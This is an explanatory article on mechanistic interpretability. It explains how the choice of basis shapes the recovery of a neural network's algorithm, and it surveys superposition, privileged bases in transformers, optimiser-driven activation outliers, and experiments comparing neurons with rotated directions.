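# Identifying the Algorithm and Basis in a Neural Network

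## What a basis is, and why the algorithm depends on it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Engineers write the training procedure but not the method the network learns, so researchers have to reconstruct that method afterwards. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The network's learned weights correspond to the program's instructions, and its internal activity corresponds to the contents of memory. Before reverse engineers can say what a program does, they must decide which stretch of memory holds which variable. The matching decision for a neural network is the choice of a basis, which is the set of directions used to describe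 its internal activity.

### Neurons, vectors and directions

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer takes several weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a learned constant to each, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each total. Each total belongs to one neuron, and the function's output is that neuron's activation. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could be replaced by a single layer.

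An activation vector is the list of a whole layer's activations on one input. With two neurons, the list has two numbers and can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. With a thousand neurons, it is an arrow in a thousand-dimensional space, but the arithmetic is the same. A direction is an arrow of length 1. The readout along a direction is how far the activation vector points along it, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. With two neurons, the readout along (1, 0) is the first neuron's activation, and the readout along (0.71, 0.71) is an equal mixture of both activations.

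A basis is a set of directions, one for each dimension of the space, that can be combined to build any activation vector in exactly one way. The neuron basis has one direction per neuron. Rotating all of those directions together, with the right angles between them preserved, gives a rotated basis, whose directions are mixtures of neurons. The rotated basis describes the same vectors equally well, and reversing the rotation recovers the original neuron activations exactly.

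The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes each layer as adding two outputs to this vector. One comes from an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and the other from an MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. Inside the MLP, one matrix maps the vector to a set of neurons, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and a second matrix maps the result back. "MLP activations" here means the neurons' values just after the nonlinear function. Because that function acts on each neuron separately, features have some reason to line up with individual neurons. Nothing comparable singles out the coordinates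 of the residual stream.

Researchers use "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is Python code", but they disagree on a more exact definition. Olah prefers to say that features are the independent units that make up a representation. He objects to calling any function of the input a feature, because a "car and cat detector" would then have the same standing as a car detector. His definition is vaguer, but it leaves room for features that humans have no words for. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing a feature must affect the model's behaviour related to the concept.

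Most of the work also assumes that each feature has its own direction, and that the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) states this assumption explicitly and calls such a representation linear. A feature may still be a very complicated function of the input, since only the step from features to activation vector has to be linear.

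### Three ways to store features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, each with strength 1 when present and 0 when absent. The simplest encoding gives each feature its own neuron. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), feature 2 has the direction (0, 1), and an input with both produces the vector (1, 1). An analyst who looks at the neurons one at a time finds that each detects a single feature.

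If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, feature 1 points along (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 along (−0.71, 0.71). Feature 1 alone then sets both neurons to 0.71, while feature 2 alone sets the first to −0.71 and the second to 0.71. These are coordinates with no ReLU applied, since a ReLU would set the negative value to zero. When both features are present, the vector is (0, 1.41), so the first neuron is zero even though both features affect it. The code therefore looks confusing when we examine one neuron at a time.

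The layer has lost no information, however. Reading (0, 1.41) along feature 1's direction gives 0 × 0.71 + 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, and reading along feature 2's direction also gives 1. This works for other strengths too. With feature 1 at 3 and feature 2 at 1, the vector is (1.41, 2.83) and the readouts are 3 and 1. Because the feature directions are still at right angles, the inverse rotation recovers both features exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of codes to distinguish two easily confused properties, the neurons' responses, which depend on the coordinate system, and the angles between the feature directions, which do not.

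A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so if it has to hold a third feature, at least two of the three must overlap. Suppose they sit 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Reading along any one of them then also picks up minus one half of each of the others, an error called interference.

| Active features | Activation vector | Three readouts | After a ReLU |
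|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| all three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one active feature, the ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero and the output is exactly right, so two numbers are enough to represent any one of the three features. With two active features, the output still identifies the correct pair, but each feature has half its true strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel, and the vector is the same as for an input with no features. As Shi and colleagues note, no decoder can tell those two cases apart.

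No inverse rotation can recover the features here, because a basis of a plane has only two directions and this code uses three. A vector therefore no longer has a unique description, since adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves it unchanged. The code works well, but only when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, so that the combinations it confuses are rare. Elhage and colleagues give this equilateral triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions.

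### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic, whatever the cause. Chan (2024) collects examples in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, including neurons in vision models that fire on both poetry and dice. He also cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to label the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. This is weaker evidence of polysemanticity than the poetry and dice example, because a neuron without a good short explanation may respond to one thing that is hard to describe briefly, or show no pattern at all. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds to multiple concepts and changing its activation affects what the model does with each of them.

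Superposition is one explanation of what these analysts saw. A layer is in superposition when it linearly represents more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions, as in the triangle. When those dimensions are neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. Each feature must change the activation of at least one neuron, or the layer would not represent it, and since there are more features than neurons, some neuron must respond to more than one feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this argument using the pigeonhole principle.

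Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In the 45-degree code, both neurons are polysemantic, yet the code holds only two features in two dimensions, and their directions are orthogonal. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) points out that when nothing in a space favours particular coordinates, training gives the model no incentive to align its features with them, so we should expect polysemantic coordinates there with or without superposition.

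Confusing the two can lead researchers to choose the wrong technique. Chan, who has worked as a grant-maker in the field, reports hearing claims that some older technique would solve superposition, but nearly all of these techniques addressed other causes of polysemantic neurons. For example, much of the research on "disentangled" representations assumes fewer underlying variables than dimensions, so its methods could undo a rotation but could not separate three variables arranged as a triangle in two dimensions.

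It is still unclear how often superposition causes polysemanticity in large models. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* argues simply that, in the residual stream, a model with 50,000 possible tokens and 768 dimensions almost certainly has more features than dimensions. This is a good argument, but it is little evidence about MLP neurons, which have to compute with features as well as store them. Chan thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of observed polysemanticity, and admits to having no demonstration of the alternatives in a real model. Two years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise in networks that have more neurons than they need.

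### Why the algorithm and the basis come as a pair

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) defines an algorithm as a graph of variables (inputs, intermediate values and outputs) with a rule that computes each variable from the ones before it. Anyone who claims that a network runs a given algorithm therefore has to say where in the activations each intermediate value is represented. Olah illustrates the difficulty with a line of code. "y = x + 5" means nothing until the reader knows what x and y stand for, which depends on how the rest of the program uses them.

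The wrong basis can make a simple rule look complicated. Suppose a layer's only rule is to copy the strength of feature 1 into feature 2. In the feature basis, that rule is a matrix with one nonzero entry. In the neuron basis of the 45-degree code, it is a matrix with the rows (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Every entry is nonzero, and none means anything by itself. With a thousand neurons and a rotation that mixes all of them, the one weight becomes a million, even though the network still computes the same thing.

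Chan gives a case where, unlike in that example, the right basis is hard to guess without knowing the algorithm. ReLU neurons cannot multiply two numbers x and y directly, but xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²], and a few ReLUs can approximate the square function with straight line segments. Chan trained a network of four neurons to multiply and consistently got a solution of this kind from different random starting points.

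Apart from scale, x + y and x − y are the axes of x and y rotated by 45 degrees. In those coordinates the algorithm is short, since it only squares both values and subtracts. An analyst who tests such a network by changing x alone and then y alone will instead find a neuron that fires when either is large, and may well call it polysemantic. The analyst is unlikely to see the identity in the weights without trying the rotation, but has little reason to try it before thinking of the identity.

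Choosing the right coordinates can reveal an algorithm, but too much freedom in choosing them can make one appear where there is none. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an analyst can match any network perfectly to any algorithm if the map from activations to variables may be any nonlinear function.

They then demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete a sentence by naming the person who receives something. They swapped internal values between inputs through a flexible learned map and checked whether the output changed as the proposed algorithm predicted. It did so 100 percent of the time. A perfect match of this sort is evidence about the map, but little evidence about the network. Allowing only linear maps removes the problem, but requires assuming that the network encodes its variables linearly.

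### The possible answers and the order of work

The features in a layer may line up with its neurons. This is convenient because a weight between two neurons can then be read as a rule connecting two features. For example, Elhage and colleagues point to neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that clearly detect curves.

The features may instead form a rotated basis. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this a trivial way to spread a code over many neurons, since the geometry is unchanged. An analyst who does not know the rotation still has to find it, in a space that may have thousands of dimensions.

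If the features are in superposition, no basis contains a direction for each of them. The analyst needs a longer list of overlapping directions and a way to decide which few are active on a given input. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of a layer with superposition as a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

The code may not even be linear. Chan cites an experiment by Conjecture, an AI safety company, in which scaling the activations of one InceptionV1 layer changed the model's label for a picture from "cougar" to "fire screen". If a vector's direction determined what it represents and its length determined only how strongly, scaling should not have changed the label. Chan adds that the result may not apply to transformers, which normalise their activations differently. Barez and colleagues list further counterexamples and treat linearity as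 an approximation that holds in some settings.

These answers can also hold within the same network. In some of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, some neurons represented a single feature and others represented several.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as a cycle of breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, testing the proposal, and revising it. When choosing a basis, it makes sense to start with the architecture, which shows without any experiment whether some operation treats the neurons specially. If one does, the analyst can test whether the neurons are easier to interpret than other directions, and search for a different basis if they are not. If no basis gives a clean account, superposition is one possible explanation, along with the other causes of polysemantic neurons. The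 analyst can propose rival algorithms once there are variables to state them in, and sometimes earlier, as with multiplication, where the algorithm suggests the basis. Finally, the analyst intervenes by changing an internal value that the algorithm specifies and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If it does not, either the algorithm or the coordinates may be wrong, and the failed test alone does not show which.

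## Working out which bases the architecture and training favour

An architecture favours a basis if rotating a layer's coordinates would change what the network computes and adjusting the neighbouring weights could not undo the change. An analyst can check this from the architecture alone, without looking at activations. Training can also favour a basis, as it does in the transformer's residual stream, where the architecture gives almost no reason to expect one.

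### Why a nonlinear function singles out the neurons

A network of two linear layers maps an input x to W₂W₁x. For any rotation R with inverse R⁻¹, replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹ changes the output to W₂R⁻¹RW₁x. This equals the original output for every input because R⁻¹R cancels, but the hidden activation vector changes from W₁x to RW₁x. Both networks compute the same function, so nothing about that function makes either set of hidden coordinates special.

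A ReLU between the layers prevents the cancellation. Suppose its input is (1, −1). Applying the ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The order matters because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, while a rotation mixes them.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out, for several nonlinear functions, which changes of coordinates can be undone by adjusting the next layer's weights. A matrix qualifies if applying it before the nonlinear function has the same effect as applying some matrix, possibly a different one, afterwards. For the ReLU, the qualifying matrices reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. Doubling a neuron's input doubles its ReLU output, so halving its outgoing weights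 restores the original result. Flipping the input's sign does not qualify, because the ReLU keeps 1 but turns −1 into 0. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, the qualifying matrices only reorder the neurons. With no nonlinear function, every invertible matrix qualifies.

This shows that the neuron axes are special to the function, but training might still make no use of them. Godfrey and colleagues therefore looked at trained image classifiers, including ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each of its blocks. They counted how many coordinates matched a labelled visual concept, then rotated the coordinates step by step and counted again. In ResNet-50, the count fell as the coordinates moved away from the neuron axes. The count did not fall in a version of ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which has no nonlinear function at that point. Both of these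 networks also had far fewer matching coordinates before any rotation.

### Moving the favoured basis away from the neurons

In an ordinary network, the nonlinear function acts along the neurons, so it is hard to tell whether features align with neurons because of that function or for some other reason. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated these explanations by building activation functions that act along other directions. One small network had 24 neurons and applied tanh, an S-shaped function, along 48 directions, most of which did not coincide with the neurons.

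The method measures whether activation vectors cluster around the chosen directions. For every pair of these directions, Bird rotates an arrow of length 1 through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle, Bird rescales the activation vectors to length 1 and records what fraction have a readout of at least 0.9 along the arrow, which means they lie within about 26 degrees of it. This fraction rises whenever the arrow passes a chosen direction if the vectors cluster around those directions, and stays flat if the vectors are spread evenly across directions.

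The networks were autoencoders trained to compress and reconstruct small images. Bird removed other things that might favour a basis. He trained the networks using gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation, and drew the initial weights from a distribution with no preferred direction. The measured layer also had no nonlinear function directly before it, so any clustering had to come from the learned weights.

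Clear oscillations in step with the chosen directions appeared only after training. Bird found no alignment with the neurons when the function acted along other directions. Because the experiment changes the favoured basis and the activations follow, it is good evidence that the nonlinear function causes the alignment. But the networks were small and the clustering was uneven, with many pairs of directions attracting almost no vectors. Bird also points out that clustering over a whole dataset suggests, but does not establish, that single directions stand for single concepts.

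### Site by site through a transformer

Researchers call a basis privileged when the architecture or training distinguishes it from its rotations. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) identified which of a transformer's internal vectors should have a privileged basis, judging by the architecture alone.

An attention module contains several heads. Each head uses matrices to compute three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, called the attention pattern. These weights determine how much of each token's value the head moves.

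| Site | What acts on its coordinates | Favoured basis expected? |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | A nonlinear function on each neuron | Yes, the neurons |
| MLP output | Matrices only | No |
| Attention pattern | The softmax, across tokens | Yes, one coordinate per token |
| Queries, keys and values | Matrices and dot products | No |
| Attention head output | Matrices only | No |
| Residual stream | Addition, matrices and normalisation | No |

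The first two rows are easy to confuse because both vectors come from the same module. The second matrix mixes the neurons' values to produce the MLP output, so the output's coordinates are those of the residual stream.

In a plain attention head, queries and keys have no favoured basis, because applying the same rotation to both leaves every dot product unchanged. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates fixed pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position, so fewer rotations leave the dot products unchanged.

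The cancellation works in the residual stream as it did in the two-layer network, except that many matrices have to change together. Every matrix that writes to the stream gets an extra rotation, and every matrix that reads from it gets the reverse. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) states formally that the rotated transformer gives the same output as the original for any input. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses this to compress language models such as LLAMA2-70B. A few very large activations make it hard to store the rest in 4 bits, because they stretch the range that those bits must cover. Rotating the stream spreads the large values over many coordinates.

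Normalisation complicates this slightly. Each module first rescales its input from the stream, usually with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. Subtracting the average singles out the direction whose entries are all equal, and the learned scales act on individual coordinates. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, which rotation does not change because it depends only on the vector's length. The usual version still has a learned scale for each coordinate, so RMSNorm favours no basis only when all coordinates share one scale.

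Elhage, Nanda and colleagues multiply the learned scales into the matrix that follows. After training, the scales are just part of how a module reads the stream. They still matter during training, however, because they are then separate parameters tied to particular coordinates.

### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the basis were arbitrary, such outliers should not appear, because a feature pointing in a random direction contributes about 1/√d of its size to each of d coordinates. A feature of size 20 in a 1,280-dimensional stream would add only about 0.56 to each.

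In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

They also wanted a measure that did not depend on a threshold, and chose kurtosis. The kurtosis of an activation vector is the average fourth power of its coordinates' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. Fourth powers magnify extreme values, so a few large coordinates raise the kurtosis sharply. A vector of 1,280 coordinates with only one nonzero entry has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280.

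Without a privileged basis, the kurtosis of an activation vector's coordinates should be 3. Each feature then points in a random direction, which one can generate by drawing every coordinate independently from a Gaussian (the bell curve) and rescaling the result to length 1. An activation vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Scaling Gaussians or adding independent ones gives another Gaussian, so the vector's coordinates should look like Gaussian samples, which have a kurtosis of 3. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah averaged the kurtosis over many tokens and found values far above 3. When they randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3.

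They then tested possible causes:

- **LayerNorm.** They replaced it with an RMSNorm that had a single learned scale. The model performed equally well, and its coordinates were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.
- **Rounding error when the model runs.** Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in separate coordinates. The researchers took the RMSNorm model and rotated all its weights after training. The change in loss (prediction error) was tiny, smaller than the variation between models trained from different random starting points.
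- **Rounding error during training, with a shared rotation.** They trained a model with one fixed random rotation between the residual stream and every module. It performed as well as the original. Kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3, but the vectors had heavy tails again once rotated back into the coordinates that the modules used.
- **Rounding error during training, with independent rotations.** A second model had a different rotation at every point where a module read from or wrote to the stream. It also performed normally, with a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream and only slight tails in the modules' own coordinates.

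The shared-rotation model is the most informative, because the outliers followed the coordinates in which the modules stored their weights. The independent rotations also show that one module has little effect alone, and that large outliers need many modules working in the same coordinates. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the weights. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah reached this conclusion by elimination and did not claim to have proved it.

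### The evidence on Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The Adam optimiser keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with small gradients therefore get larger steps than they would under SGD.

Suppose two weights have the gradient (1, 0.1). Ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign, SGD moves along (1, 0.1). Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size and moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78), and Adam moves along (1, 1) in the new coordinates. Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), which is a different direction from Adam's original step, whereas SGD's step is the same in both coordinate systems.

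Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this inside attention heads, where rotating the query and key weights together does not change the function. He trained pairs of small transformers on addition with remainders. The starting weights in each pair differed only by such a rotation. Under SGD, the two copies diverged only by rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as copies that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 percent. The copies stayed together under a version of Adam with one shared scale for all weights, which suggests that scaling each weight separately caused the divergence.

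This proves that Adam's path depends on the basis, but testing whether Adam produces outliers requires training the same model with different optimisers. A language model with 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, reaches an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) above 100 under Adam but stays near 0 throughout training under SGD with momentum. The comparison used such a small model because SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

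Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 models. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which also scales each weight separately, and about 3 with SGD. Their SGD model predicted text worse than the others, so judging from this comparison alone, the outliers could simply come with better training. The comparison in the 12-million-parameter model avoids this problem because both optimisers reached the same loss. Kaul and colleagues also built OrthoAdam, which runs Adam in a rotated basis. Together with a change to the softmax, it lowered kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without hurting performance. Changing the softmax alone did not remove the outliers.

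Adam is only part of the explanation. He, Noci and colleagues varied both the optimiser and the architecture in models with 125 million parameters in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024). The optimisers they tested included SOAP, which applies Adam's rule in a rotated coordinate system that it updates during training. They also designed a transformer block without the usual normalisation layers.

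| Block | Adam variant (AdamW) | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with LayerNorm | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Redesigned, without the usual normalisation | 12.0 | 1.2 |

These figures use a different definition of kurtosis, which compares each coordinate's typical size over many inputs and has a minimum of 1, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. Either change removed most of the outliers, and the two together nearly eliminated them. This is consistent with the finding that replacing LayerNorm made no difference, because every kind of normalisation He and colleagues tried also produced outliers, including one with no learned scales. Among their changes to normalisation, only removing the layers reduced the outliers.

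An identity they derived suggests why. If the activations are scaled so that their average squared value is 1, the kurtosis times a constant, plus the squared overlaps between different coordinates, equals the sum of the squared dot products between all the activation vectors. Rotation doesn't change those dot products, so the choice of basis only affects how the total is split between kurtosis and overlaps. If a network gives different inputs similar vectors, the total grows, so the kurtosis or the overlaps must grow too. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 also had the most similar vectors.

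*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) proposes that the optimiser also plays a role. Adam scales weights separately and does not easily build up overlaps between coordinates, so the growth goes into kurtosis, while SOAP can spread it across directions. This explanation fits the table, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their part of the argument is not rigorous, because the overlaps could in principle absorb all the growth.

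Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested this at a larger scale, in models with 1.4 billion parameters. After 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam. It was still 1,575 when they switched to Muon, an optimiser that does not scale weights separately, but kept Adam for the embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token. It fell to 0.04 only when they also gave each normalisation layer a single shared scale and added a learned matrix to spread the embeddings over many coordinates. With all three changes, a model trained on a trillion tokens stayed free of outliers. So replacing the main optimiser is not enough to prevent outliers if other parts of the model still favour particular coordinates.

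### What kurtosis can tell an analyst

A kurtosis well above 3 shows that a basis is privileged, but activations in a privileged basis can also have a kurtosis of 3. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah note that this would happen if each feature had its own coordinate and the strengths of the features were Gaussian. They consider this unlikely because many features seem to be sparse, and sparse features with their own coordinates would produce heavy tails.

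High kurtosis also doesn't justify interpreting the coordinates one by one. In the 200-million-parameter model, the outliers made up less than 5 percent of the coordinates in a typical layer, and they could account for the high kurtosis even if every other coordinate were an arbitrary mixture. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are large whatever the input, and suggest that these outliers are by-products of the optimiser that correspond to nothing in the text. This is still a hypothesis, since a coordinate that is always large could carry information in small variations around its usual value.

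Transformers can work without the outliers, since the models with shared and independent rotations had none in the residual stream and matched the original model's performance. Attention heads often put most of their weight on an uninformative token, such as the first, when there is no useful information to move. Park and colleagues also tested an earlier theory that attributed outliers to this behaviour. The heads in the outlier-free model still behaved this way, without any unusually large activations.

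## Testing neurons against rotated directions

Kurtosis can show that a layer's coordinates are unusual, but not whether they correspond to anything outside the layer. To test this, researchers measure how well the coordinates match an outside target, then rotate the layer randomly and measure again. If the random directions match equally well, the original coordinates have no special relation to the target.

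### How the test works

The target is a set of variables measured on the same inputs as the layer, such as human labels (for example, whether a sentence is grammatical) or the activations of another network. The version below comes from *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026).

1. Record the layer's activation vectors and the target variables on many inputs, and set some of the inputs aside for testing.
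2. For each target variable, use the training inputs to find the coordinate that correlates with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively.
3. Measure the correlation between the same pair on the test inputs, and average over the target variables. This gives the native score.
4. Multiply the activation vectors by a random rotation matrix and repeat steps 2 and 3. The average over ten such rotations gives the random score.
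5. Use the training inputs to search for the rotation that matches the target best, and score it on the test inputs. This gives the optimal score.

The separate test inputs matter because a layer has so many coordinates that a few will correlate with any target by luck.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, and each tracks one of 1,000 independent features with equal variance. If those features are the target, the native and optimal scores are both 1. A random rotation turns every coordinate into a mixture of all the features. Each coordinate's correlation with any one feature is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, and its best match reaches only about 0.1. If the network had stored the same features in an arbitrary rotated basis, the native score would also be about 0.1, while the optimal score would still be 1.

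A rotation R preserves the distance between every pair of activation vectors. The squared distance between x and y is (x − y)ᵀ(x − y). After the rotation it is (x − y)ᵀRᵀR(x − y), which is equal because RᵀR is the identity. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart. A 45-degree rotation moves them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are also 1.41 apart. Many standard methods for comparing networks use only these distances, so they can't detect such a change of basis.

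The analyst can also rotate the layer partway. Any rotation consists of separate turns in perpendicular planes, so multiplying each angle by a fraction α gives a partial rotation. When α is 0.5, for example, a 90-degree turn becomes a 45-degree turn. A score that falls steadily as α goes from 0 to 1 is more convincing than a single comparison between two bases.

The meaning of a high native score depends on the target. If the target is another network, the score shows that similar axes recur in both, which de Varda and colleagues call convergence. If the target is a labelled property, the score is evidence about content, meaning that the axes line up with something people can interpret. Neither result shows whether the network needs its particular axes to work. To test that, researchers have to rotate the network's own computation and check whether its performance drops.

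### Two early studies that disagreed

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared neurons with random directions by eye. They collected the held-out images that most activated each neuron and those with the largest readouts along random directions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke. The top images for one random direction shared either a straight upper stroke or a rounded lower one. They saw similar patterns in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, and concluded that the neuron basis was no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer.

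Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with a score in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent, and compared those regions with the labelled regions for each of 1,197 concepts. The score was the area the two sets of regions shared, divided by the total area they covered together. They treated a neuron as a detector for a concept if this score exceeded 0.04, and counted how many different concepts had a detector.

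They applied this to 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. After a random rotation, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), again concluded that neurons are significantly more interpretable than an arbitrary basis.

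Both sets of observations can be correct because the two studies measured different things. Images with very large readouts along the same direction tend to have similar activation vectors, and a trained classifier tends to give similar vectors to similar images. The top images should therefore look alike even for a random direction. They also don't show how the direction responds to the rest of the data. A direction's top ten images may all be of dogs even if it responds little to most other dogs and moderately to cars. The score that Bau and colleagues used penalises both errors. It also uses a fixed list of concepts, whereas people looking at a few images can invent a description to fit them, such as the either-or description of the random direction above.

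The scored experiment is better evidence, but it has limits. The threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8 percent of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. The experiment also tests only for concepts that people had labelled, so a direction that tracks something unlabelled gets no credit. The 80 percent drop therefore shows that the neurons match more of the labelled concepts than the rotated directions do, but not that the rotated directions are meaningless.

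### Whether a network can work in a rotated basis

Bau and colleagues rotated the activations after the layer had computed them, so the next layer could reverse the rotation and the network classified images as well as before. Rotating the values before a ReLU changes what the ReLU removes, and later layers may not be able to compensate.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tried this in a small convolutional network that classified photographs with 92 percent accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values before the nonlinear function. They then froze that layer, so that training could not undo the rotation inside it, and retrained all the later layers. They repeated these steps for each later layer in turn.

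The error rose significantly even after retraining, and it rose more as the rotations reached deeper layers. It was about as high as when the same layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing just one layer also raised the error.

Fixed rotations did not cause this harm in the transformers that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained, but those rotations acted on the residual stream and were in place from the start of training. In the convolutional network, each layer had learned its weights for the original axes, so the weights no longer fit after the rotation. The convolutional experiment shows that a trained layer depends on its basis, but not whether the network could have learned to use a different one from the start.

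### Whether separate networks find the same axes

If only one basis worked, networks trained from different random starting weights should end up with the same neurons, perhaps in a different order. Brown and colleagues tested this by training pairs of image classifiers and matching their neurons one to one, as closely as possible overall. The average match was far from perfect and barely changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except among the narrowest networks, untrained pairs matched better than trained pairs. Many different bases therefore seem to support good performance.

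Earlier research had appeared to show more agreement. If researchers reorder the neurons of one wide network to match another's and then average the two sets of weights, the averaged network loses little accuracy on simple image tasks. But Brown and colleagues found that greater width also reduced this loss when they skipped the reordering, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Their explanation is that wide networks tolerate the other network's weights as they would noise, so a successful average is weak evidence that two networks have the same neurons.

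The researchers brought the bases of two networks closer together by giving them the same early layers. They copied the first few blocks of one trained network into another, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to significantly improve the match between later neurons. The method worked in a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Both designs have a residual stream, which the researchers suggest encourages later layers to keep the basis the early ones set.

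Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, use a weaker test, which checks only whether neurons in two networks match better than they would after a random rotation. They needed a score that ignores the order of the neurons and works for networks of different sizes. Matching every neuron to its most similar partner is unreliable, because a very wide network contains a good partner for almost any neuron. Suppose networks X and Y have nothing in common, and network Z contains copies of all the neurons in both. Matching X's neurons to Z's, or Y's to Z's, gives a perfect score, which wrongly suggests that X and Y are alike.

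Soft matching instead gives every neuron in a network equal weight. It distributes each neuron's weight over the neurons in the other network to maximize the average correlation, while requiring that each of those neurons also receive an equal total. Half of Z's neurons must then be matched with neurons they correlate poorly with, so Z's similarity to X is only 0.5.

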